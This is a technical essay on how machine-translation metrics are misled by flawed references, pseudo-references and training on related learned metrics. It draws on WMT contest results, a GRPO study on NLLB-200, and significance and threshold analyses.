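Three of the eight metrics tested were QE metrics, whose scores do not depend on the reference. The other two reference-based metrics, BERTScore and UniTE, failed on names in 95% and 65% of segments, respectively. COMET-22 was not tested, and related metrics are a poor guide to how it would have performed, because UniTE and xCOMET both use XLM-R networks but their results for names differ widely.

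The learned metrics had more trouble than chrF with references in the wrong language, which is consistent with COMET-22's high scores for Ukrainian output in place of Russian. On average, a reference in an unrelated language worsened the MetricX score by only 0.8 points out of 25, compared with 7.1 points for an unrelated sentence in the right language.

Lower scores don't harm a comparison if every system loses about the same amount. When *REBEAL* ranked nine systems against damaged references, five of the seven kinds of damage reordered at most two of the 36 system pairs. References in the wrong language reordered three or four pairs for xCOMET and MetricX. Replaced names reordered six to eight pairs for chrF and one to three for xCOMET and MetricX.

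### How a reference with the wrong name can raise a score

It is easy to see why a metric might overlook a wrong name, which is a small part of the text. It is harder to see why the wrong name should raise the score. Suppose the system's translation is "Maria postponed the meeting again yesterday", and that Maria is the right name. These are its chrF scores against three possible references:

| Reference | chrF |
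|---|---|
| Maria put off the meeting again yesterday | 76.1 |
| Peter put off the meeting again yesterday | 67.2 |
| Peter postponed the meeting again yesterday | 86.3 |

Changing only the name lowers the score by nine points. The wrong reference gives the higher score only if the rest of its wording is closer to the translation. chrF ignores the source, so its score does not depend on which name is correct, and the longer match on "postponed" outweighs the mismatch on "Peter".

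Something similar probably happened in *REBEAL*. Replacing names raised chrF by 43 points on average, which new names alone could not do. The rise was smaller in segments where more names had changed (33 points, compared with 49 where the fewest had). In the paper's German example, the reference with the replaced name also words the rest of the sentence differently from the clean reference. The paper describes the damaged references as the clean ones with new names, but they may have come from another translation that was closer to the one being scored.

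If so, the 98% mainly shows how much chrF depends on wording. The same flaw could have affected the learned metrics' figures and the changes in ranking, since a reference worded like one system's output favours that system. The results still give some reason for concern about names, because xCOMET failed more often when fewer names were replaced (in 38% of the segments with the fewest and 9% of those with the most), and real references with a wrong name usually have just one.

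### When a metric chooses the reference

References can also come from machines. Ten language pairs in the 2026 contest had no human reference, so *In the Blind* built substitutes, called pseudo-references. Seven models translated each document, most of them several times with different prompts. Three QE metrics (MetricX-24, COMET-Kiwi and xCOMET) scored the candidates, and a program kept one.

The first version of this program chose a text in the wrong language for about 150 of 3,277 documents. For Kazakh, 51 of the 198 chosen texts were in Russian. If those references had been used, a system that had drifted into Russian while training on a QE reward would have matched them well, and its chrF score would have risen when it normally drops sharply. The researchers removed all of these errors by subtracting points from any candidate that a language-identification program placed in the wrong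 language.

A language check does not remove subtler preferences. The final program relied almost entirely on MetricX-24 to choose translations, and human raters later scored its choices. Where it had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reference averaged 81.4 out of 100, within about two points of the strongest systems in the contest. Where it had kept one from the five open models, the reference averaged 65.2, at least 14 points behind those systems. Gemini's contest entry averaged 82.8 on the first group of texts and 82.5 on the second, so the second group was not harder. MetricX had overrated many of the open models' translations, which then became references for other metrics.

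A system trained with MetricX as the reward learns to produce whatever MetricX overrates. References chosen with MetricX also contain more of it, so the system's chrF score against them can rise for the same reason as its reward. Even chrF, like BLEU and COMET-22, then takes on part of the MetricX family's error through the reference.

The models that wrote the references also gain an advantage. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the pseudo-references. It had the highest chrF score against them, but human raters placed it eighth.

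Even so, the pseudo-references ranked systems well overall. *In the Blind* compared them with human translations made from scratch for 1,363 segments, which raters had scored 5.7 points higher on average. When 30 systems were ranked by chrF, the ranking correlated with the human ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human translations. However, a bias towards one or two systems has little effect on a ranking of 30, but it could decide a comparison between two versions of one system, which is what a developer needs after a training run. The test also used only chrF and the six language pairs that had human translations.

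### Why matching the reference's style raises the score

Every translator has habits, such as preferring "put off" to "postponed", writing out numbers or addressing the reader formally. If the translator of a test set always writes "put off", a system that learns to do the same raises its chrF score for the sentence about Maria from 76.1 to 100, even though its translation means the same as before and is no better.

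A system can pick up such habits when developers fine-tune it on earlier references by the same translators, or on the output of a model used in writing the references. It cannot learn them directly from a pure QE reward, but many developers fine-tune on reference translations before applying reinforcement learning. If they compare the final system with the original model, the rise in BLEU may come from the fine-tuning. Comparing the final system with the fine-tuned model instead isolates the effect of the reward.

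In the 2025 contest, Lavie and colleagues found that programs for correcting translations often improved them while moving them further from the human reference.

Many translators follow the structure of the source more closely than a native writer would. *In the Blind* cites a 2020 finding by Freitag, Grangier and Caswell that ordinary references reward this kind of wording, and that paraphrased references change how metrics rank systems. Post-edited references probably contain more of it, because the editor starts from a machine's sentence and changes only what seems wrong.

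QE metrics may also favour post-edited wording. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that scores translations without a reference. The judge gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations made from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the post-edited text was more polished, or that the judge penalises freer translation. Human raters ranked the translations made from scratch first, which supports the second explanation. If a QE reward also penalises freer translation, training on it could make a system more literal, which would also raise its n-gram scores against post-edited references.

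### Evidence that references still help

None of this means that metrics do better without references. Two teams in the 2025 contest entered the same metric with and without one. One was MetricX-25, and the other was TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Lavie and colleagues measured their agreement with the human raters:

| Metric | Whole systems, without reference | Whole systems, with reference | Segments, without reference | Segments, with reference |
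|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.539 |

The reference helped both metrics at both levels, although the choice of metric made a larger difference for whole systems.

How much a reference helps a metric depends on the reference's quality. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs: five in which the human reference had beaten every system, and three in which it had placed around the middle (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). With the weaker references, system-level agreement with the raters was lower by 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.043 for COMET-22. COMET-22 also compares the translation with the source, which may explain why its agreement was less affected.

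The languages themselves account for some of these differences. GPT-4.1, which judged without references, fell by 0.030 in the same comparison, while several smaller language models improved by more than 0.15. Among earlier contests, *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) found that poor references can badly damage metrics' reliability, but the organisers of the 2020 contest had found that reference quality made very little difference.

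### Using several references, or post-edited ones

A second reference gives a good translation another wording to match and reduces the effect of a mistake in the first. Unlike BLEU, COMET-22 accepts only one reference at a time, so a developer has to score the translation against each reference and average the results.

Averaging over references helps less when they share errors, just as it does with metrics. If *R* has a variance of 0.4 for one reference, averaging over two independent references reduces it to 0.2. If half of that variance is common to both, for example because two editors corrected the same machine translation, it falls only to 0.3. Even separate translators will share some errors, since both can misread a difficult passage. In the English–German data from 2024, raters marked errors in 42% of the segments of one reference and 48% of the other. If the errors were independent,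 both references would be flawed in about 20% of segments, and the true figure is probably higher.

Post-editing costs less than translating from scratch, and the results can be good. In the 2026 ratings, post-edited translations came second when *In the Blind* averaged the scores by document and eighth when it averaged them by segment. But a post-edited reference keeps some of the machine's wording, which favours that machine and any system trained on its output.

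For 2026, WMT labels each reference as human, post-edited or pseudo. *In the Blind* also provides a public record of which model wrote each of its pseudo-references. A developer can use it to leave out segments whose reference came from a model related to the system under test. Leaving them out does not remove the influence of MetricX, which helped to choose nearly all the pseudo-references, so a developer who trained on MetricX needs references from another source.

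## How to read independent metrics that disagree

Independent metrics can disagree even when the references are good. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained a system on two scores and judged it by four others. Those four agree for some languages and conflict for others, so the study is useful practice in interpreting such results.

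### Two rewards, four checks and 13 languages

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues started from NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model for about 200 languages, in two sizes with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters (600M and 1.3B). They used GRPO to train each size separately for 13 languages, always translating from English. The model sampled 12 translations of each source sentence, and the reward for each translation was the average of its COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE scores. LaBSE is a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, even across languages, and its score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation.

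Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained on 997 English sentences from FLORES-200, without their reference translations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the 600M model on the same sentences with the reference translations (supervised training). They tested the models on 1,012 other FLORES sentences with chrF++, BLEU, COMET-22 and BERTScore.

The paper's description of its metrics says COMET-22 has "no overlap with the reward family", but the caption of its main results table says COMET-22 "shares architectural lineage with COMET-Kiwi". The caption is right, since the two metrics have related encoders and were trained on many of the same human ratings. A rise in COMET-22 after this GRPO training is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than the paper suggests, while a fall is a stronger warning. BERTScore is a more independent check here because it ran on mBERT, Google's multilingual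 BERT network, and wasn't trained on human ratings.

Because COMET-22 is related to COMET-Kiwi, the reward used in GRPO, it also favours GRPO over supervised training, which did not use COMET-Kiwi. For Japanese, GRPO raised the 600M model's COMET-22 score three times as much as supervised training did, but raised chrF++ less. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GRPO conveyed the meaning better, but errors shared by COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi would produce the same result. BERTScore also rose slightly more under GRPO, so the advantage may be partly real.

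In ten of the 13 languages, COMET-22 rose more under supervised training despite this bias. Supervised training has its own advantage, because the model can learn the habits of the people who translated FLORES.

These are the changes from the original 600M model for five of the languages, with three passes through the data for supervised training:

| Language | Training | chrF++ | COMET-22 | BERTScore |
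|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | supervised | +5.67 | +0.100 | +0.138 |
| Traditional Chinese | GRPO | +5.07 | +0.092 | +0.115 |
| Japanese | supervised | +1.46 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| Japanese | GRPO | +0.86 | +0.018 | +0.011 |
| Yoruba | supervised | +1.56 | −0.022 | −0.001 |
| Yoruba | GRPO | +0.97 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| Tibetan | supervised | +2.85 | +0.068 | +0.032 |
| Tibetan | GRPO | +3.01 | +0.004 | +0.012 |
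| Belarusian | supervised | +0.43 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| Belarusian | GRPO | +0.55 | −0.008 | 0.000 |

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report two different sets of chrF++ figures for the same 600M model. For Traditional Chinese, the original model scores 16.60 in one table, with a gain of 5.07 from GRPO, and 13.90 in another, with a gain of 3.94. One set may be plain chrF, which gives higher scores for text without spaces, but the Tibetan baseline is the same in both, which counts against this explanation.

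### Traditional Chinese: every measure rises

The evidence of improvement is convincing for Traditional Chinese, where all four metrics rose for both model sizes. With the 1.3B model, GRPO raised chrF++ by 5.03, COMET-22 by 0.086 and character-level BLEU by 9.20. A bilingual rater who compared 50 pairs of translations preferred the trained 600M model in 68% and the original in 8%.

The gain may not be typical, though, because NLLB-200 often mixes Traditional and Simplified characters, and fixing such a basic fault would raise scores on almost any metric.

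Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains tend to be largest where the original model is weakest, but their figures for the 1.3B model show the opposite. Across the 12 languages other than Traditional Chinese, the correlation between the original chrF++ score and the gain was +0.67, so languages with higher original scores tended to gain more.

### Yoruba and Tibetan: check the encoder first

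Supervised training raised the chrF++ score for Yoruba by 1.56 and lowered the COMET-22 score by 0.022. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues see this as a warning that training on a few references can harm quality. But the encoders of COMET-22 (XLM-R) and COMET-Kiwi do not cover Yoruba, as Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) confirm in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*.

Wang and colleagues also had bilingual speakers rate Yoruba translations of FLORES sentences by the same 600M version of NLLB-200. These are the rank correlations between the metrics and the ratings of 239 sentences:

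| Metric | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.150 |
| chrF++ | 0.204 |
| BERTScore | 0.250 |
| AfriCOMET (multi-task version) | 0.365 |

COMET-22 did worse than chrF++ here, but better on Yoruba translations of film texts and TED talks. The safest conclusion is that neither metric is reliable enough for Yoruba to be trusted over the other.

The chrF++ gain on FLORES also appears on NTREX-128, a set of news texts with its own references, where the supervised model scored 2.13 points higher than the original. The model may have learned to translate better, or it may have learned a spelling convention. Yoruba uses tone marks that many writers leave out, and a model that started adding them consistently would match references that include them more often, even if its word choices were no better.

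A metric trained for the language could help separate these explanations. One candidate is AfriCOMET, which Wang and colleagues built on a version of XLM-R further pretrained on African languages. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a successor on new ratings of African-language translations, including 4,717 for Yoruba. Both metrics were also trained on WMT ratings, so they are related to COMET-Kiwi and only partly independent checks on the GRPO model. This overlap does not matter for the supervised model, which had no metric as its reward.

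With the 1.3B model, GRPO raised chrF++ for Yoruba by only 0.12 and lowered COMET-22 by 0.006. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest that this is reward hacking. It may be, but two changes this small, one of them on a metric that barely works for Yoruba, cannot establish it.

Tibetan is a more extreme case. *MC²* (2023) reports that XLM-R's vocabulary contains only three Tibetan tokens and that its pretraining included no Tibetan. COMET-22 is built on XLM-R, so it therefore receives most Tibetan text as unknown tokens. Numbers, punctuation and any Latin letters can still affect its score.

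Both training methods raised Tibetan's chrF++ by about 3 points, but COMET-22 rose by 0.068 under supervised training and by 0.004 under GRPO. A COMET-22 gap that large would be strong evidence for the supervised model in German, but in Tibetan it could come from something as trivial as punctuation that matches the references better.

BERTScore also favours the supervised model, but this is weak confirmation. *CINO* (2022) found that mBERT, too, turns many Tibetan tokens into unknown tokens, so the two metrics may agree because they share this weakness.

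COMET-Kiwi was also of little use as a Tibetan reward. Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues scored six versions of each of 50 sentences, ranging from the reference to nonsense. They correlated the scores with the versions' quality ranks. Rank 1 was the best, so a perfect metric would get −1. For Tibetan, LaBSE got −0.89 and COMET-Kiwi only −0.12. For every other language, even Yoruba, COMET-Kiwi got −0.81 or closer to −1. This is an easy test because most of the versions were deliberately damaged.

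LaBSE therefore probably provided nearly all the useful guidance for Tibetan. Of the four metrics, only chrF++ gives usable evidence, since BLEU has no standard tokeniser for the language. With the 600M model, chrF++ rose about equally under both methods. With the 1.3B model, GRPO raised chrF++ by 1.33, while COMET-22 fell by an uninformative 0.002.

### Belarusian: a fall that deserves attention

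GRPO lowered the 600M model's COMET-22 score for Belarusian by 0.008. Lack of coverage was not the reason, since XLM-R covers Belarusian and COMET-Kiwi reached −0.94 in the six-version test. Because COMET-22 is related to the reward, its fall counts for more than the 0.55 rise in chrF++, especially as BERTScore did not change and BLEU fell by 0.34.

A second GRPO run, trained on 10,000 English news sentences, also showed no reliable gain. Its chrF++ score on NTREX was 0.63 below the original model's. The supervised model fell by 0.54 on the same texts, so the change of subject matter may be partly responsible. The 600M model probably did not get better at Belarusian and may have got slightly worse. The 1.3B model hardly changed, gaining 0.14 on chrF++ and nothing on COMET-22.

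One easy check is to compare output length before and after training, since longer translations can raise chrF++ while lowering BLEU.

### What 50 comparisons can show

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also had people compare the original and trained 600M models for Turkish, Bengali and Polish. Each language had one rater and 50 pairs, a few of which went unrated.

| Language | Preferred GRPO | Preferred original | Tie |
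|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 34 | 4 | 12 |
| Turkish | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Bengali | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Polish | 16 | 19 | 11 |

Only the Chinese result was statistically significant. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues interpret the other results as showing that people do not notice small gains and that GRPO did not make Turkish or Polish translations worse. They acknowledge that the study is too small to support strong conclusions about small gains.

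After excluding ties, 42 Turkish comparisons remain, and GRPO had to win at least 27 of them to pass the test. If people really preferred the GRPO-trained model 60% of the time, it would win 27 or more only about one time in three. It won 21, which is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 36% to 64%. For Bengali, with 23 comparisons left, the range is about 22% to 59%. The results therefore don't rule out either a useful improvement or a noticeable decline.

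The test was also one-sided. It could detect only a preference for GRPO, so even a clear preference for the original model would have appeared as a failure to find improvement.

Evaluations often use too few examples to detect a difference between systems. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) warns that small samples can lead to claims that machine translation equals human translation. In summarisation, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that when two systems are 1 to 2 points apart on ROUGE, an n-gram metric, human ratings would detect a difference about 20% of the time with 100 examples and about half the time with 500.

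The Chinese result holds despite this criticism because the preference was so strong. Even with only 38 untied pairs, the plausible range is about 76% to 96%. But the result still depends on one person's taste, and adding more sentences would not correct that.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

Automatic scores also depend on which sentences happen to be in the test set. The usual way to measure this is paired bootstrap resampling, which *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes. For the FLORES test set, it works as follows:

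1. Draw 1,012 sentences at random from the 1,012 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some sentences will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both systems on this same draw and note which is better.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.

If the new system scores higher in at least 95% of the draws, researchers usually call the difference significant. Each draw uses the same sentences for both systems, so a draw with many hard sentences lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them. For a metric that averages segment scores, such as COMET-22, researchers can test the same difference with a paired *t*-test, which takes less computation.

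Suppose the difference between two systems' COMET-22 scores varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure). With 1,012 segments, the average difference has a standard error of 0.08/√1,012, or about 0.0025, so a gain of 0.0056 would be significant. With 100 segments, the standard error would be 0.008, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 segments, even a gain of 0.002 would be significant.

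BLEU needs large test sets too. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimate in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that 2,000 sentences give about a 75% chance of detecting a real difference of 1 BLEU point. With 1,012 sentences, the chance would be a little under half. The Belarusian fall of 0.34 is smaller still, so it is barely informative on its own.

Many researchers don't test whether score differences are statistically significant. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 papers and found that no more than 65% reported significance tests in any year. It also gives an example in which chrF showed a significant difference between systems but BLEU did not. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) found that BLEU, chrF and COMET agreed on one system as significantly better than all the others in only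 five translation directions at the 2022 translation contest.

Significance tests on two metrics can give conflicting results without either test being wrong, because the metrics can reliably measure different things. Each test checks only whether one metric's score would remain higher on similar sentences. A significant rise in COMET-22 is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of sentences, but it may still come from errors that COMET-22 shares with the reward.

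### How large a difference people agree with

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how large a difference in a metric has to be before human raters usually agree on which system is better. They used 6,530 pairs of systems that people had evaluated, covering 94 languages. For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and counted how often the metric and the raters preferred the same system. A smooth curve through the results then gave these thresholds, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

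| Metric | 60% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 2.34 | never reached |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 1.73 |

On COMET-22's scale of 0 to 1, the 80% threshold is 0.0056. Unlike a significance level, it doesn't become easier to reach with a larger test set. When Kocmi and colleagues enlarged their samples, the average difference between two systems stayed roughly the same while the *p*-value kept falling.

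GRPO raised the 600M model's COMET-22 score by more than 0.0056 in only four of the 13 languages: Basque, Japanese and the two forms of Chinese. The average gain was 0.0128 across all 13 languages, but only 0.0036 without the two forms of Chinese. Zouhar and colleagues warn against such averages because one unusual language can dominate them, and suggest also counting the languages in which a system wins.

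The organisers of the 2024 metrics contest asked a stricter question, using MQM ratings for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. They estimated how large a metric difference has to be for an 80% chance that the human scores differ significantly. They also estimated the size needed for an 80% chance that the metric's own difference is significant. The ranges cover the three language pairs:

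| Metric | Metric difference probably significant | Human difference probably significant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.89 to 0.97 | 1.4 to 11 |
| chrF | 0.77 to 0.89 | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0043 to 0.0055 | 0.017 to 0.021 |

A COMET-22 difference can be statistically significant even when it is only about a quarter of the size needed to make a significant difference in human evaluation likely. For BLEU, the size needed depends heavily on the language pair: 1.4 points for Japanese–Chinese, 5.4 for English–German and 11 for English–Spanish. The English–Spanish figure is very uncertain, but clearly no single BLEU threshold works for all language pairs.

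The thresholds of 0.0056 and 0.017 do not conflict. At a difference of 0.0056, raters will probably prefer the system with the higher COMET-22 score, perhaps by a small margin. A human evaluation is likely to find that preference statistically significant only when the difference reaches 0.017.

### Why these thresholds fail after training on a related metric

Both analyses used the systems that developers and contestants happened to build. Few of the systems in the first analysis were probably trained on a learned metric, so a higher COMET-22 score usually came with better translations. Training on COMET-Kiwi changes the relation between COMET-22 scores and translation quality.

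In the worked model of shared error, a metric related to the reward rose 1.5 times as much as true quality. If COMET-22 behaved this way, a rise of 0.0084 would indicate the improvement that 0.0056 normally does. For a strong system whose candidates differed little in quality, the related metric rose three times as much as true quality, so the threshold would be 0.0168. The right multiplier depends on the system, the language and the length of training, and a developer cannot know it without human ratings.

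No multiplier helps if quality falls while the metric rises. Larger differences are safer to trust with ordinary systems, and the curves rely on this. After long optimisation, however, an unusually large gain can mean that the system is exploiting the metric. The system that learned to write hotel reviews raised its BLEURT score by 15%, far more than any threshold requires.

The thresholds can fail in the opposite direction for n-gram metrics. Reranking with BLEURT improved English–German translations but lowered BLEU by almost nine points, nearly four times BLEU's threshold for 80% agreement.

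How similar the two systems are also matters. When Kocmi and colleagues compared a system with an improved version of itself, a gain of 2 BLEU agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, the figure was about 55%, close to chance. The versions of a system before and after a short, cautious GRPO run are probably similar enough for the 90% figure to apply. But training on a learned metric can change the wording so much that the two versions resemble unrelated systems.

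The thresholds from Kocmi and colleagues also exclude languages that the common encoders did not support, so the figure of 0.0056 does not apply to Tibetan.

Their general advice is to use COMET-Kiwi as the main metric, together with one of a different type, such as BLEURT. But they also warn against judging a system with the metric used to train it, which rules out COMET-Kiwi for systems trained on it.

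### Common patterns and the next test

A second test set is useful even when all the scores rise on the first. After the GRPO run on news sentences, the 600M model's Swahili scores on FLORES rose by 2.22 on chrF++ and by 0.009 on both COMET-22 and BERTScore. On NTREX, its chrF++ score was 0.09 lower than the original model's. The improvement may apply only to some kinds of text, or the model's wording may have moved closer to that of the FLORES references.

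Before interpreting any pattern, a developer should confirm that each learned metric's encoder covers the language and that the output is in the right language and of normal length. The patterns below assume that the reward has risen.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics rise | The translations are better; the output is longer; or its style has moved towards that of the references. | Score a second test set with references by other translators. If the gain disappears there, style or subject matter is the likely cause. |
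| Only the reward and related metrics rise | The system exploits an error that these metrics share; or the improvement is real but too small for the outside metrics to detect. | Score many more segments. If the outside metrics still do not move, have raters compare the segments where the reward rose most. |
| Learned metrics rise and n-gram metrics fall | The translations are good but use different words from the reference; or they contain additions, vague paraphrases or other faults that the learned metrics overrate. | Score against a second, independently worded reference, then have raters compare segments where the two kinds of metric moved in opposite directions. |
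| N-gram metrics rise and learned metrics fall | The learned metrics do not work for the language; the system has copied the references' spelling or style; or the wording matches better while the meaning or fluency has got worse. | Use a learned metric trained on ratings for that language and references by other translators. If the learned score still falls, have raters mark errors in meaning and fluency separately. |

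## Other safeguards: mixed panels, corrected scores, LLM judges and human raters

Interpreting several metrics separately takes judgement, and contest organisers need a single ranking. A common solution is to average different kinds of metric and hope that their errors cancel. Such ensembles helped when Kovacs and colleagues reranked Gemini's translations. The 2025 translation contest also averaged metrics this way, though some developers had trained their systems on the same kinds of metric.

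### The mixed panel of 2025

For most language pairs, the organisers combined five scores. Two came from large language models (LLMs), GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which graded translations without a reference. MetricX-24 and xCOMET-XL used the reference, and COMET-Kiwi XL did not. Because the five use different scales, Kocmi and colleagues first rescaled each one:

*rescaled score* = (*system's score* − *median score*) / (*best score* − *25th percentile*)

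They then averaged the five scores with equal weights and rescaled the average so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the total number of systems. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score prevents one terrible system from pushing the other systems' scores close together.

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. The human raters ranked it as follows among about 20 entries per pair. A range means a significance test could not determine the exact rank.

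| Place in the human ranking | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 1–3 or 1–4 | English–Korean, English–Italian |
| 2 | English–Russian, English–Czech |
| 2–3 or 2–4 | Czech–Ukrainian, English–Chinese, English–Serbian |
| 3–7, 4–5 or 4–7 | Japanese–Chinese, English–Ukrainian, Czech–German |
| 5, 5–6 or 6 | English–Icelandic, English–Estonian, English–Maasai |
| 8–12 | English–Japanese |
| 11–16 | English–Egyptian Arabic |
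| 19 (last) | English–Bhojpuri |

The system was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs, and for Russian and Czech only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it. But the panel ranked it first for Icelandic, where raters gave it 63.2 out of 100 and Gemini 77.6, and for Egyptian Arabic, where raters gave it 3.2.

Kocmi and colleagues suspect Tencent's training, which used GRPO with two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and a DeepSeek-V3 judge that graded translations by the GEMBA method. The panel contained the smaller xCOMET-XL and two judges that used a version of GEMBA, so three of its five members were closely related to the rewards. In its technical report on the Hunyuan-MT models, Tencent describes the same two rewards and evaluates the models with xCOMET-XXL, which is one of those rewards, and COMET-Kiwi, which comes from the same developer as xCOMET-XXL.

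The separate scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* help locate the error. Lower MetricX scores are better, and the last column gives the later human scores.

| Language and system | COMET-Kiwi XL | MetricX error | xCOMET-XL | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 5.5 | 0.639 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
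| Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 6.2 | 0.574 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech: GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 6.6 | 0.576 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 5.7 | 0.388 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic: GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 7.8 | 0.265 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic: Command A | 0.533 | 8.5 | 0.238 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

For Czech, Shy-hunyuan-MT led on all three learned metrics and came third with both LLM judges. For Egyptian Arabic, it led or tied for the lead on the learned metrics and came seventh with both judges. The learned metrics outweighed the judges in both cases. For Arabic, the judges' rankings were much closer to those of the human raters. GPT-4.1 placed six systems above Shy-hunyuan-MT, including the five machine systems that the raters liked best. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard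 Arabic instead, which a metric would probably miss if its input doesn't specify the target language.

Dropping the learned metrics and keeping the LLM judges would not have removed every ranking error. For Czech, both LLM judges ranked GPT-4.1's translations first or second, while human raters ranked them between seventh and ninth. The human raters ranked the system with the highest learned-metric scores second.

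The worked model of shared error gives a rough idea of how much a panel like this can help. Suppose that three of five metrics belong to the reward's family and rise by 1.98, while two unrelated judges rise by the true gain, 1.32. The average rises by 1.72, which overstates the gain by 30% instead of 50%. The median would still overstate it by 50%, since the middle value is 1.98. This example also assumes that the judges are unrelated to the reward, which is generous here because Tencent had trained on a judge too.

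The panel's metrics often disagreed about individual paragraphs. Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph by each metric, and in 24% of cases a translation's highest and lowest ranks were at least six tenths of the field apart. This disagreement doesn't show that the metrics are independent, because random disagreements average out over a test set, leaving the errors that the metrics share.

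### What WMT changed in 2026

In 2025, the automatic ranking also determined which systems the human raters saw. The organisers took the eight best small open systems, then filled the remaining places, up to about 18, in order of automatic score. An entry tuned to the panel could therefore push a better one out of the human evaluation.

WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every submission to its 2026 contest except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking. To make this affordable, WMT shows raters several translations side by side and allocates more of the ratings to the better systems. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe this way of allocating ratings and report that the 2026 contest used it live.

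In their simplest successful version, people first rate five segments from every system. The software then repeatedly picks a system at random, with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, and someone rates that system's next segment. If there were four systems and their ranks never changed, the leader would get 48% of the further ratings and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. The method therefore collects few ratings for systems that are clearly behind.

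Zouhar and colleagues simulated this on 290,000 ratings from the 2023 to 2025 contests. They scored agreement with the full ranking, counting mistakes near the top most heavily; a score of 1 is perfect. Equal allocation averaged 0.924 and allocation by rank averaged 0.951.

Systems may be rated on different segments, which would be unfair if some segments are harder. Zouhar and colleagues handle this by treating each rating as the sum of the system's quality, the segment's difficulty and noise, then estimating the missing ratings. Raters may still become stricter as the evaluation proceeds, because the translations they see keep getting better.

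This method is useful for choosing among many versions saved during a training run, where the reward is a poor guide to which is best. It doesn't help a developer compare one system before and after training, since there are only two systems to rate.

### Correcting an inflated score

Instead of outvoting an inflated metric, Pombal and colleagues try to repair it. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates what the metric would have given a system if nobody had optimised the system for it. It has three steps:

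1. Take systems that did not use the affected metric, and collect their scores on that metric and on several others.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the affected metric from the others.
3. Apply the formula to the system that did use the metric, and put the prediction in place of the measured score.

Suppose that COMET-22 is the affected metric, and that among ordinary systems it follows this rule (all the numbers are invented):

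*COMET-22* = 50 + 0.3 × *chrF* + 0.25 × *judge's score*

Before training, a system has a chrF score of 55 and a judge's score of 80. The rule predicts a COMET-22 score of 86.5, which matches the developer's measurement. After training, chrF is 54 and the judge's score is 82. The rule now predicts a COMET-22 score of 86.7, but the developer measures 88.0. The measured gain is 1.5 points, and the corrected gain is 0.2.

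On data from the 2024 translation contest, MINTADJUST ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs, especially among high-quality systems. It also outperformed the combined automatic ranking the organisers used that year.

The correction depends on the other metrics being accurate. If the developer had also trained on the judge, inflating its score from 78 to 82, the rule would have predicted 85.7 from the correct score of 78. The system had got worse, but the corrected score, based on 82, would have shown a small improvement. In the 2025 contest, one entry had trained on metrics related to three of the five used, so MINTADJUST would have had little uncontaminated evidence for correcting that entry's score.

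The rule above can also err in the other direction. Training on a learned metric often changes the wording, which lowers chrF even if quality stays the same. A harmless fall of four chrF points would take 1.2 points off the predicted COMET-22 score. The formula comes from systems that had not been through such training, but it applies their relation between chrF and COMET-22 to every system.

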